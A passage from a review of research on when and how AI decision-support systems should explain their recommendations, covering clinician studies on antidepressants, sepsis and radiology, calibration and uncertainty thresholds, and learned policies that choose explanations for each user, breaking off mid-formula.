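Cognitive forcing may also carry over poorly to medicine, even though it originated there. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring an independent assessment of the case did not make human oversight more effective. The paper suggests that the requirement might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though diagnoses would take longer. It also cautions that the result may not hold for other uses, such as image classification. Experiments from 2026 also had physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

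Buçinca and colleagues proposed that designers use forcing only in the small share of cases where it would probably improve the decision, and predict which cases these are from the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. Other researchers have since built policies that choose the type of help for each case.

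## Antidepressants and sepsis: what clinicians short of time wanted

A primary care appointment in the United States averages about 20 minutes. In that time a doctor may have to ask a patient about depression and other illnesses and choose one of about two dozen antidepressants. Guidelines give little help with the choice, and about a third of patients still have not recovered after trying four drugs.

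In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (2021), Jacobs, He and colleagues asked primary care clinicians what kind of AI would help them. They showed ten clinicians a prototype that suggested drugs and estimated how likely the patient was to stop treatment early. A chart listed the items in the patient's record that contributed most to the estimate. The clinicians found the chart unnecessary. One called the items "a little random" and couldn't see how they would change the treatment.

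The clinicians rarely brought up trust themselves. When asked about it, they said they had no time to judge each prediction in front of a patient. They expected to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on clinical trials, the backing of a medical society or their colleagues' experience.

The researchers therefore replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model. They showed the new version to eight clinicians, four of whom had also seen the first. The prototype now predicted a high risk that a fairly healthy, middle-aged woman would stop treatment. The clinicians had not expected this, and this time they wanted an explanation. One asked whether patients like her stopped because of side effects or because the drug didn't work. When the output conflicted with what they knew, most clinicians abandoned it.

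Jacobs and colleagues recommended on-request explanations that show how and why the AI departs from the usual guideline. For example, if the guideline recommends one drug and the model another, the explanation would cover only the facts about the patient that led to the different recommendation. That would be quicker to read than a full list of features and would answer the question a surprised clinician is likely to have. But the researchers did not build or test such explanations, and they based the proposal on interviews with 14 clinicians from one medical centre.

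### Wrong antidepressants with convincing reasons

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports a separate experiment that measured what clinicians did with explanations. In it, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, each chose an antidepressant for 17 patient descriptions, five without AI and 12 with a simulated recommendation. Eight of the recommendations were correct and four were wrong.

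Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

- Placebo: a sentence stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. This let the researchers separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content.
- Feature-based: four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation.
- Rule-based: prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

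Five specialists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without AI. The table gives their average scores with AI.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rule-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
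| All recommendations | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong recommendations significantly lowered clinicians' scores, while correct ones raised them so little that the difference could be due to chance. Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with AI, almost the same as without it. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667. Underreliance therefore lowered their scores more than overreliance did, although the paper mostly discusses the harm from wrong advice.

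Clinicians scored lowest when wrong recommendations came with feature-based explanations, the only combination that was significantly worse than having no AI. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can worsen overreliance, but the more relevant comparison, with wrong recommendations that had no explanation, gives weaker support for this. Clinicians scored 0.262 with the explanations and 0.298 without them, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The experiment does show that a list of features failed to protect clinicians from bad advice.

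The scores are also hard to interpret. A clinician who chose a merely fair drug every time would have scored 0.5, well above the average of 0.357. The clinicians may have chosen badly, or the five specialists, all from the northeastern United States, may have had stricter or otherwise different views about good prescribing.

### Treating sepsis with an AI's advice

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Intensive-care doctors often have to raise a patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both. They may need to choose quickly, and even afterwards nobody can be sure whether a different treatment would have worked better for that patient.

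In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of both treatments for the next four hours. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each group, it uses past records to estimate how well patients would do under each of 25 dose combinations, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The researchers trained their version on the records of 18,143 patients.

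They then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients taken from real records. They deliberately picked moments at which the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done. For each treatment, participants chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. They saw a different display for each patient, always in this order:

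1. No AI.
2. The recommendation in words.
3. The recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in a group.
4. The recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the AI's estimates and coloured to show how often clinicians had chosen each.

Participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw only words. But they chose the same combination as the AI about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation.

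Explanations therefore had no detectable effect on reliance, but the study could easily have missed one. Clinicians made only 24 decisions with each display, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess the statistical significance of agreement with the AI. The displays appeared in a fixed order, so any effect they had can't be separated from the effect of practice. The chart of measurements explained why a patient belonged to a group, but not why the recommended treatment was best for that group.

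The explanations may also have taken some effort to use. Participants rated cases about one point harder with the chart of treatments than with no AI. One clinician had assumed that the recommendation depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, didn't find it on the chart of measurements, and spent time guessing where the advice came from.

### Following half of a recommendation

From the recordings, the researchers identified four patterns of behaviour.

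| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did with the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without any influence from the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted the recommendation or decided alone |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

These labels apply to clinicians, whose behavior varied from case to case. The 12 negotiators ignored the AI in 18 of their 36 decisions. Across all 24 clinicians, the AI had no apparent influence on 45 of 72 decisions. Experience didn't explain the pattern, and the two clinicians who accepted at least some of the AI's advice in every case were both senior physicians.

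Negotiation makes reliance hard to measure. One clinician had no real objection to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. It is hard to say whether this clinician followed the advice. Suppose an AI recommends both treatments, but only the fluids are right. A doctor who gives only fluids has made the best decision. If researchers require a complete match, they will record that the doctor rejected advice that was half right. If they accept any match, they will record that the doctor followed advice that was partly wrong, which looks like overreliance.

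Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four behaviours to appropriate reliance when there is no clear right answer. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises the whole practice of treating AI output as something a user accepts or rejects, including in some of the same researchers' work. A trial would need a way to record partial and delayed acceptance.

Negotiation also affects what an explanation should contain. The chart of measurements helped clinicians decide how seriously to take a recommendation as a whole, but didn't help them judge the fluids and the vasopressor separately. The chart of alternative treatments seems to have been better for this. One clinician had planned to restart vasopressors, saw that very few others had done so in similar cases, and gave fluids instead.

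### Disagreement as a reason to explain

Clinicians who ignored the AI were often already confident in their own plan. Reading its advice took time and sometimes left them with doubts, but it didn't change what they did. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that a system could adjust how visible and complex its recommendations are, based on the clinician's confidence or on whether the clinician and the AI disagree. They did not test this, and many of their participants said that once they trusted the AI, they would want to see it confirm all their decisions.

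Disagreement between the clinician and the AI is different from uncertainty in the model. Suppose a sepsis system states its confidence and explains its recommendations only when confidence is below 90%. A doctor plans to give fluids to two patients. For the first, the system recommends a vasopressor with 95% confidence. The doctor disagrees and would probably like to know why the system recommends it, but gets no explanation. For the second, the system recommends fluids with 55% confidence and explains a treatment the doctor was already going to give. A system that responded to disagreement would explain only the first recommendation.

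As a rough calculation, suppose a radiologist working alone makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis on 80 of 100 scans, the software is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 scans, and a disagreement trigger will show an explanation for each. The software will be right on 18 of these, where a good explanation could prevent underreliance. On the other eight, the radiologist will be right and the explanation will support the wrong diagnosis. Both will be wrong on two more scans, but no explanation will appear because they agree. They will share more mistakes if the same scans are hard for both.

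A disagreement trigger is therefore mainly a way to reduce underreliance, and it could increase overreliance if the explanations are persuasive. Its clear advantage over an on-request design is that people who disagree with the AI would see an explanation without having to ask for it. In Dhaliwal's financial experiment, people who disagreed strongly with the system opened few explanations. The drawback is that the software needs the clinician's plan first. A doctor might have to enter a decision before seeing the AI's, which would add a step to every case, including the many in which they agree.

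The AI Clinician also shows why a designer might combine the two triggers. Its estimates for several treatments are often similar. If it ranks a vasopressor barely above fluids, a doctor who prefers fluids disagrees with the ranking, but by the model's estimates the choice makes little difference, so an explanation might not be worth the interruption.

### How much detail clinicians ask for

More recent interviews mostly support a short summary with further detail available on request. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The clinicians wanted a basic summary first and the option to "click down and get deeper". But one warned that anything requiring several clicks or moving between pages would be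 distracting, so the further detail would have to be very easy to reach. No consultants (senior doctors) took part, and they might want something different.

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts and found a similar preference for layers. The interviews were about information on the model as a whole, such as which patients its training data covered, and not explanations of individual recommendations. Some of the experts suggested a pop-up warning when a clinician uses a model on the wrong kind of patient. The clinicians were divided, partly out of concern that people would tire of pop-ups and stop reading them. An explanation that opens by itself when the model is uncertain could meet the same resistance.

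Rahman's interviewees valued explanations most while they were still learning to trust a tool, and expected to need them less once they knew it well. They were not very worried when two methods gave different explanations for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. This is a little troubling, because they saw only accurate alerts. On a ward, clinicians would not know in advance which alerts were accurate, and might need the explanation to find out.

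These preferences are not evidence that clinicians would make better decisions with the design they asked for. In the antidepressant experiment, participants who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful and to feel more confident in their choices. Yet those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Greater familiarity was also associated with slightly less accurate choices.

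In emergency care, too, clinicians' opinions of AI support did not match its effect on their performance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni and Kim, 2025) reports an online experiment on medical emergencies with 35 clinicians from six health systems. The clinicians made more correct decisions when the AI both summarised information and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI, but they were sharply divided over the recommendations, which also involved a trade-off between accuracy and time. Time pressure may also change how much people rely on advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists' average reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Clinicians who say in an unhurried interview that they would open an explanation may not do so in an emergency.

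## An experiment with explanations that change when the model is unsure

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested a version of uncertainty-triggered explanation on online participants. Their adaptive system explained only the recommended answer when the model was confident, and added an explanation of the second most likely answer when it was unsure. The experiment shows whether a fuller explanation helps people deal with doubtful advice. Because the system always gave an explanation, the experiment can't show what happens when one is missing, or how much time that would save.

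### Tasks that people and the AI did about equally well

Bansal and colleagues noticed that in eight earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI would have done better with no person involved. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy simply by making people agree with the AI more often. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either did alone, so they chose questions on which both were about equally accurate.

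The experiment used three tasks and 1,626 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the tasks, participants read 50 reviews of beers or books and decided whether each was mostly positive or negative. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly. In pilot tests, people working alone correctly classified 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task used 20 four-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI answered 65% of these correctly, compared with 67% for people.

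After screening, about 100 people took part in each condition. They found out after every answer whether they had been right. In the review tasks, they could earn a bonus by scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by just copying the AI.

The idea for the adaptive design came from a pilot study with the beer reviews. Highlighting the words that supported the recommended label made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting the evidence for both labels reduced that loss of accuracy, but people did slightly worse overall. The researchers hoped to combine the benefits by highlighting evidence for only the recommended label when the model was confident and for both labels when it wasn't.

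For example, the AI wrongly labelled one book review positive with 62.7% confidence. Because confidence was low, the display highlighted the most negative sentence as well as the most positive one. A hurried reader who saw only the positive highlight could have missed the review's negative ending.

The researchers compared this design with four others: no AI, a recommendation with its confidence but no explanation, an explanation of the top answer every time, and an explanation of the top two every time. For the reviews, they also tried an adaptive version in which a researcher chose the highlights, in case the machine's highlights were too poor to help. For the law-school questions, a researcher prepared all the explanations as written arguments, drawing mostly on the preparation book.

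### Calibration and the median threshold

An uncertainty trigger needs a sensible measure of confidence. The language model that labelled the reviews was accurate but poorly calibrated, which is common in neural networks. To check calibration, one can group past cases by the model's confidence and count the right answers in each group. If a model gave 100 answers at 90% confidence and only 75 were right, it is overconfident in that range.

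Bansal and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which uses past cases to convert raw confidence into a more realistic figure. Let *p* be the model's raw confidence in a past case, and let *y* be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Isotonic regression finds the function *f* that minimises the sum of (*f*(*p*) − *y*)² over all past cases, on condition that *f* never decreases as *p* rises (*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, 2026). An algorithm does this by merging neighbouring groups of cases when the group with higher confidence has lower accuracy. The table shows this with invented numbers.

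| Raw confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 | 62% |
| 80% | 78 | 74% |
| 90% | 70 | 74% |
| 99% | 91 | 91% |

The model was less accurate at 90% confidence than at 80%, so the algorithm merges the two groups and assigns each group their combined accuracy, 148 out of 200.

The method is flexible because it makes no other assumption about how the raw scores go wrong, but it can overfit when there are few past cases. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such methods, adds that the top group can end up with a corrected confidence of 100%. This would happen if a hospital had only 30 past cases in that group and the model got them all right, which a model with a true error rate of 5% would do about one time in five.

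Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at the median confidence, which was 89.2% for the beer reviews and 88.9% for the book reviews. Half of the 50 reviews in each task therefore got highlights for both labels. The split between right and wrong recommendations happened to be the same in both tasks.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below the threshold | 18 | 7 |
| Confidence above the threshold | 24 | 1 |

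The threshold worked well for detecting errors, since seven of the eight wrong labels fell below it. But most of the labels below it were right.

A median threshold controls how many explanations people see, but it isn't based on where explanations help. The researchers left the search for a better threshold to future work, and later systems learn from data when to explain. A median threshold also depends very little on calibration, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. It changes the percentage on the screen but hardly changes which cases fall in the lower half. Calibration matters much more with a fixed threshold such as 90%, because an overconfident model might flag almost no cases as uncertain.

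### Less agreement, but no gain in accuracy

When the model was unsure, participants who saw the adaptive explanations agreed with it less often, as intended, than those who saw only the evidence for the recommended answer. Bansal and colleagues call this result suggestive.

Explanations that changed when the model was unsure did not make people significantly more accurate than showing them only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The *p*-values were 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for the law-school questions. No other form of explanation did either, in any of the three tasks, and highlights chosen by a researcher did no better than the machine's. In the beer task, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people without AI and 84% for the AI alone.

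This null result is fairly informative. The beer task had about 100 people in each condition, and their scores typically varied by five or six percentage points, so the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three points.

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. To improve when the model was confident, participants had to agree with it more often but still catch the rare cases in which it was wrong. This is difficult and slow, and the design didn't help them do it. To improve when the model was unsure, they had to disagree with it more often and also find the right answer themselves. Seeing evidence for both answers may have made them suspicious without making them better at the task.

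The second reason applies slightly differently to the review tasks. There were only two labels, so anyone who rejected a wrong one automatically chose the right one. The hard part was knowing which labels to reject. Of the 25 uncertain labels, seven were wrong and 18 were right. If the extra highlights made someone equally suspicious of all 25, so that they rejected one more in every five, they would on average correct 1.4 mistakes and make 3.6 new ones. In a yes-or-no task, general suspicion lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right in more than half of the flagged cases, so the explanation has to help people tell which labels are wrong.

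The confidence score may also have left little for the explanations to add. The researchers analysed 409 participants' answers about how they had used the AI. Of these participants, 90 mentioned its confidence, and about a quarter of those 90 had set their own cut-off. One accepted any AI answer with a confidence above 85%. People mentioned confidence about equally often with and without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also suggests this. It compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation, and found no effect on how confident participants were in their own decisions. Participants were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high.

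As in the experiments with clinicians, people's opinions were a poor guide to their performance. In the beer task, 70% of participants found the AI helpful when they saw adaptive highlights chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnoses. The reviews were probably an easy test for explanations, because participants could check every highlight against the full text in seconds, while a radiologist can't check a heatmap so easily.

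### How a threshold can fail

The most obvious failure is a confident error. Only one of the eight wrong labels in each review task was of this kind, but the researchers had picked unambiguous reviews, and the share could be much higher elsewhere. Confident errors are also rare enough that a trial would need very many cases to study them. Ordinary calibration might lower all scores of 97% to 94%, but it can't pick out the wrong answers among them. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) therefore proposes separating predictions by how reliable they seem before correcting each group differently.

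Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients, each with 90% confidence. It is right for 828 of the 900 patients under 80 and for 72 of the 100 older patients. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses are right, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong for 28% of the older patients, and clinicians would see no explanations for these patients if explanations appeared only when confidence was below 90%.

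One remedy is to tell users where the model performs poorly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this with 225 people on three kinds of task. Descriptions of how the model performed on particular subgroups helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. This only works for subgroups that someone has examined.

A threshold can also stop working when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital calibrated. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) points out that isotonic regression guarantees calibration only for the cases used to fit it. The guarantee doesn't cover even the next patient at the original hospital. The correction will usually still be roughly right for that patient, but it may not be at a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients. If the model is overconfident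 at the new hospital, clinicians will see few explanations and may conclude that the model is doing well.

The last problem is that people may take a missing explanation as reassurance. Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to believe what they are told unless something makes them suspicious, and a recommendation without an explanation may give them no reason for suspicion.

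The closest evidence comes from computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In an experiment reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed many cancers when the software marked the wrong place or nothing. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe the same pattern in earlier research and suggest that marks drawn on the image may worsen the problem by capturing attention. The comparison with explanations is imperfect because a mammogram without marks looks like an all-clear, whereas a clinician who sees no explanation still sees the recommendation and can doubt it.

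The same mammogram experiment compared automatic marks with marks that participants had to request. Participants missed more cancers when they had to request marks (32% versus 26%), but they raised false alarms on fewer of the cancer-free images (17% versus 30%). Cognitive forcing had a similar effect in the meal task, reducing one kind of mistake and increasing another.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

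An example with invented numbers shows how these problems affect the choice between always showing explanations and showing them only when the model is uncertain. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong. The system flags the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence, which include 40 of the errors. Clinicians take 10 seconds to read an explanation, and they notice 50% of errors without one and 65% with one.

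| Display | Errors caught in flagged cases | Errors caught in other cases | Total caught | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 20 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 30 | 0 minutes |
| Uncertainty-triggered | 26 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 36 | 33 minutes |
| Always-on | 26 of 40 | 13 of 20 | 39 | 167 minutes |

Triggered explanations provide two-thirds of the benefit of always-on explanations and save about 133 minutes of reading. Compared with no explanations, they require between five and six minutes of reading for each additional error caught. Explaining the other 800 cases as well catches three more errors, with about 44 minutes of reading for each. Spending 44 minutes to catch one error would be a bad use of a doctor's time if the error concerns a routine blood test, but a very good use if it is a missed cancer.

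Now suppose that clinicians take silence as reassurance and notice only 40% of the errors in unflagged cases. With triggered explanations, they then catch 34 errors instead of 36. Triggered explanations remain better than none unless detection in the unflagged cases falls below 20%. Poor calibration also reduces the number of errors caught. If only 20 of the 60 errors fall in the flagged cases, perhaps because the hospital is new to the model, clinicians catch 33 errors with triggered explanations, even if they don't take silence as reassurance.

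The example depends most on the assumption that explanations help people notice errors at all. A rise from 50% to 65% multiplies the odds of noticing an error by about 1.9. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that written explanations did not make people override wrong advice more often, and its 95% confidence interval for the same ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20. An effect as large as the example's would therefore be surprising for explanations of that kind. If explanations instead persuaded people to accept wrong advice and lowered detection to 45%, the order would reverse, and people would catch 27 errors with always-on explanations, 28 with triggered ones and 30 with none.

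The example also leaves out underreliance. The AI is right in 160 of the 200 flagged cases. If the explanations made clinicians wrongly reject six of these correct recommendations, those rejections would cancel the gain from catching six more errors, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Participants faced the same difficulty with the 25 uncertain reviews.

### Later tests of confidence and explanation

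Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, looked at whether explanations help more when the model is confident or when it is unsure. They reanalysed data from 242 online participants who judged loan or job applications with the help of an AI's recommendation and confidence level. Every participant in the analysis also saw some kind of explanation. Some saw how much each detail of the application had contributed to the recommendation, while others saw a more general summary of how the model worked.

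When the AI was right, people were most accurate if it was also confident and explained the individual case. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, and a case-specific explanation multiplied them by about 1.5 compared with a general one. The case-specific explanation helped about equally at both levels of confidence (interaction *p* = 0.73), so these results don't support reserving such explanations for either confident or uncertain recommendations.

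People may also have agreed with the AI more often simply because its advice looked more convincing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a similar comparison with physicians. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with explanations of the individual case and 85.3% accurate with explanations of the model in general. When the AI was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with case explanations and 26.1% accurate with model explanations.

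Cau and Spano also examined cases in which the AI was wrong and unsure, which an uncertainty trigger is meant to help with. Participants with a low need for cognition followed the wrong advice less often when they saw a case-specific explanation instead of a general one, while those with a high need for cognition followed it more often. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking are better at finding reasons to believe a plausible explanation. If the result is real, the same trigger would protect some clinicians and mislead others, but it is based on only 133 decisions and was barely significant (*p* = 0.041).

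Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with university students and found that the best form of help depended on the task. In one, 100 students worked out the missing picture in visual patterns with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probability for every possible answer found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation. The overall difference between the forms of help was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and each form was tested on only 20 students, who saw four wrong answers each, so the result is only weak evidence for showing confidence instead of explanations.

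In another experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions with an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Here, written explanations clearly did best.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Right answer found when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

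The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The language model's explanations may have worked better because the researchers had asked it to comment on every answer option, so students could compare them. The probabilities were less useful, partly because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability. A threshold would have classed these errors as safe, whereas students could at least look for the flaw in a written argument.

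Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy on the visual puzzles would have changed if a rule had chosen between the student's answer and the AI's. The rule used the AI's answer when its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, because students had rejected many correct AI answers that met the threshold. But when the AI was wrong, the share of correct final answers would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule also accepted wrong answers that met it. A threshold can therefore improve average accuracy while making overreliance worse. The researchers did not test the rule on new participants, and it replaces some of the person's decisions without providing an explanation.

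A different approach is to tell people how often the AI has been right in similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 online participants, who used a person's age, education, job and other details to judge whether their income was above $80,000. The AI was right 80% of the time. To find where it was less accurate, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to group people by how often the AI was right about them. The display could then show, for example, that the AI was 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

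| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Showing accuracy for similar people did not work better than showing ordinary confidence, perhaps because the decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's mistakes.

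The researchers had the AI make eight mistakes in 40 cases. For four of the mistakes, the confidence and the accuracy for similar people were both low, as they should be, and for the other four both were misleadingly high. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants shown these figures followed the wrong advice less often when the figures were low and more often when they were high. Showing confidence multiplied the odds of following the overconfident errors by about 2.8, and showing accuracy for similar people multiplied them by about 1.9, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

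*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by several of the same researchers and a colleague from a medical centre, uses this experiment to make recommendations for physicians. It describes information about similar past cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that, because people who saw this information were more likely to follow confident errors than people who saw no reliability information. Information about similar cases may mislead people less than a confidence score does, but a larger experiment, preferably with physicians, would have to confirm this.

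## Systems that learn when to explain

A confidence threshold decides when to explain from the chance that the model is wrong. But an explanation only helps if it changes what the clinician does, and by enough to be worth the reading time. A designer could therefore show an explanation only when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the time it takes. To write this as a formula, let:

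- *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- *o*₀ and *o*₁ be the chance that this clinician follows the recommendation if it is wrong, without and with the explanation
- *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the chance that this clinician rejects the recommendation if it is right, without and with the explanation
- *H* be the harm from following wrong advice, and *K* the harm from rejecting right advice
- *c* be the cost of the time the explanation takes

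The system should explain when

*p* × (*o*₀ − *o*₁) × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (*u*₀ − *u*₁) × *K* > *c*

The left side is the harm the explanation prevents by reducing overreliance plus the harm it prevents by reducing underreliance. Either term is negative if the explanation makes that kind of mistake more common.

Suppose that reading an explanation takes ten seconds and that either mistake is as bad as losing ten minutes of a radiologist's time. The table applies the rule to four invented cases.

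| Case | Model's confidence | Follows wrong advice, without → with explanation | Rejects right advice, without → with explanation | Expected harm prevented | Explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, useful explanation | 70% | 50% → 40% | 20% → 15% | 39 seconds | Yes |
| Expert who spots most errors anyway | 70% | 10% → 8% | 5% → 5% | 4 seconds | No |
| Trainee, persuasive but unhelpful explanation | 70% | 50% → 60% | 20% → 20% | −18 seconds | No |
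| Trainee who distrusts the software | 95% | 50% → 50% | 20% → 10% | 57 seconds | Yes |

With a 90% threshold, the system would explain the three uncertain recommendations but not the confident one, where an explanation helps most. Even a perfectly calibrated model provides only *p*. The other quantities depend on the clinician and the explanation, and it is hard to guess even whether an explanation will help. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which an intervention such as an explanation improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened it and six with no explicit effect.

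A system can instead estimate these effects from what people do. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support works best for each person. Its options included expert consensus and a language model's prediction, so it does not specifically decide when to explain. Researchers have tested several related systems, mostly on people with no medical training.

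### Choosing explanations for quiz players

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) built a system that chose explanations for each player and question in Quizbowl, a trivia game. A Quizbowl question appears word by word, starting with the most obscure clue. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong.

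An AI always displayed its best guess. The system could also show the AI's top five guesses with its confidence in each, similar questions from its training data, highlights on influential words, or a signal that the AI's guess was probably right. There were 20 possible combinations, including one with no additions.

The system used LinUCB, an algorithm for problems in which each choice yields both a result and some information. For each combination, it predicted the player's score from features such as the AI's confidence and the player's accuracy so far. It then chose the combination with the highest value of

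predicted score + *k* × uncertainty about that prediction

The uncertainty term makes the system try combinations it knows little about, and a larger *k* means more experimenting. After each question, the algorithm updated its predictions using the player's actual score. Earlier correct answers scored higher, with 0.3 for one halfway through the question and 0.05 for one at the end, which gave the system an incentive to avoid explanations that slowed people down.

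Twenty experienced players answered 144 new questions in a live tournament, and 20 crowdworkers answered 60 questions each on their own. The experts scored higher with selected explanations than with all the explanations at once, and higher than the AI playing alone. Without explanations, the crowdworkers did far worse than the AI. With selected explanations they about matched it, but did only slightly better than when they saw every explanation. Feng and Boyd-Graber plot the gains as curves without stating their size. With so few players, differences in skill between the groups could account for some of the gains.

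The system also needed about 60 questions of learning before it settled on highlights. It first favoured the list of alternative guesses, perhaps because this was the easiest to understand. Quiz players provide a score within a minute or so, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and many scans never get a definite answer.

### Learning from past decisions

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used offline reinforcement learning in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning finds which action leads to the best results in each situation. The offline version learns this from existing records, without experimenting on people while they work.

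Participants chose which of two sets of exercises was better for a fictional person. One was an obese 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. To collect the records, the researchers had 142 people make 24 decisions each with varying types of help. They set up the learning problem as follows:

- **State:** the participant's need for cognition, initial knowledge and record on the concept being tested; which of four concepts decided the answer, such as safety; and whether the AI was right. This gave 64 possible states.
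- **Action:** no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or both of these on request.
- **Reward:** (1 − λ) × *now* + λ × *later*, where *now* is 1 if the current answer is right and *later* is 1 if the person answers a later test question on the same concept correctly without help.

Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning. The algorithm, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *h*) of the long-term value of giving help *h* in state *s*. It updates the estimate after each recorded decision:

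*Q*(*s*, *h*) ← *Q*(*s*, *h*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *h*′) − *Q*(*s*, *h*)]

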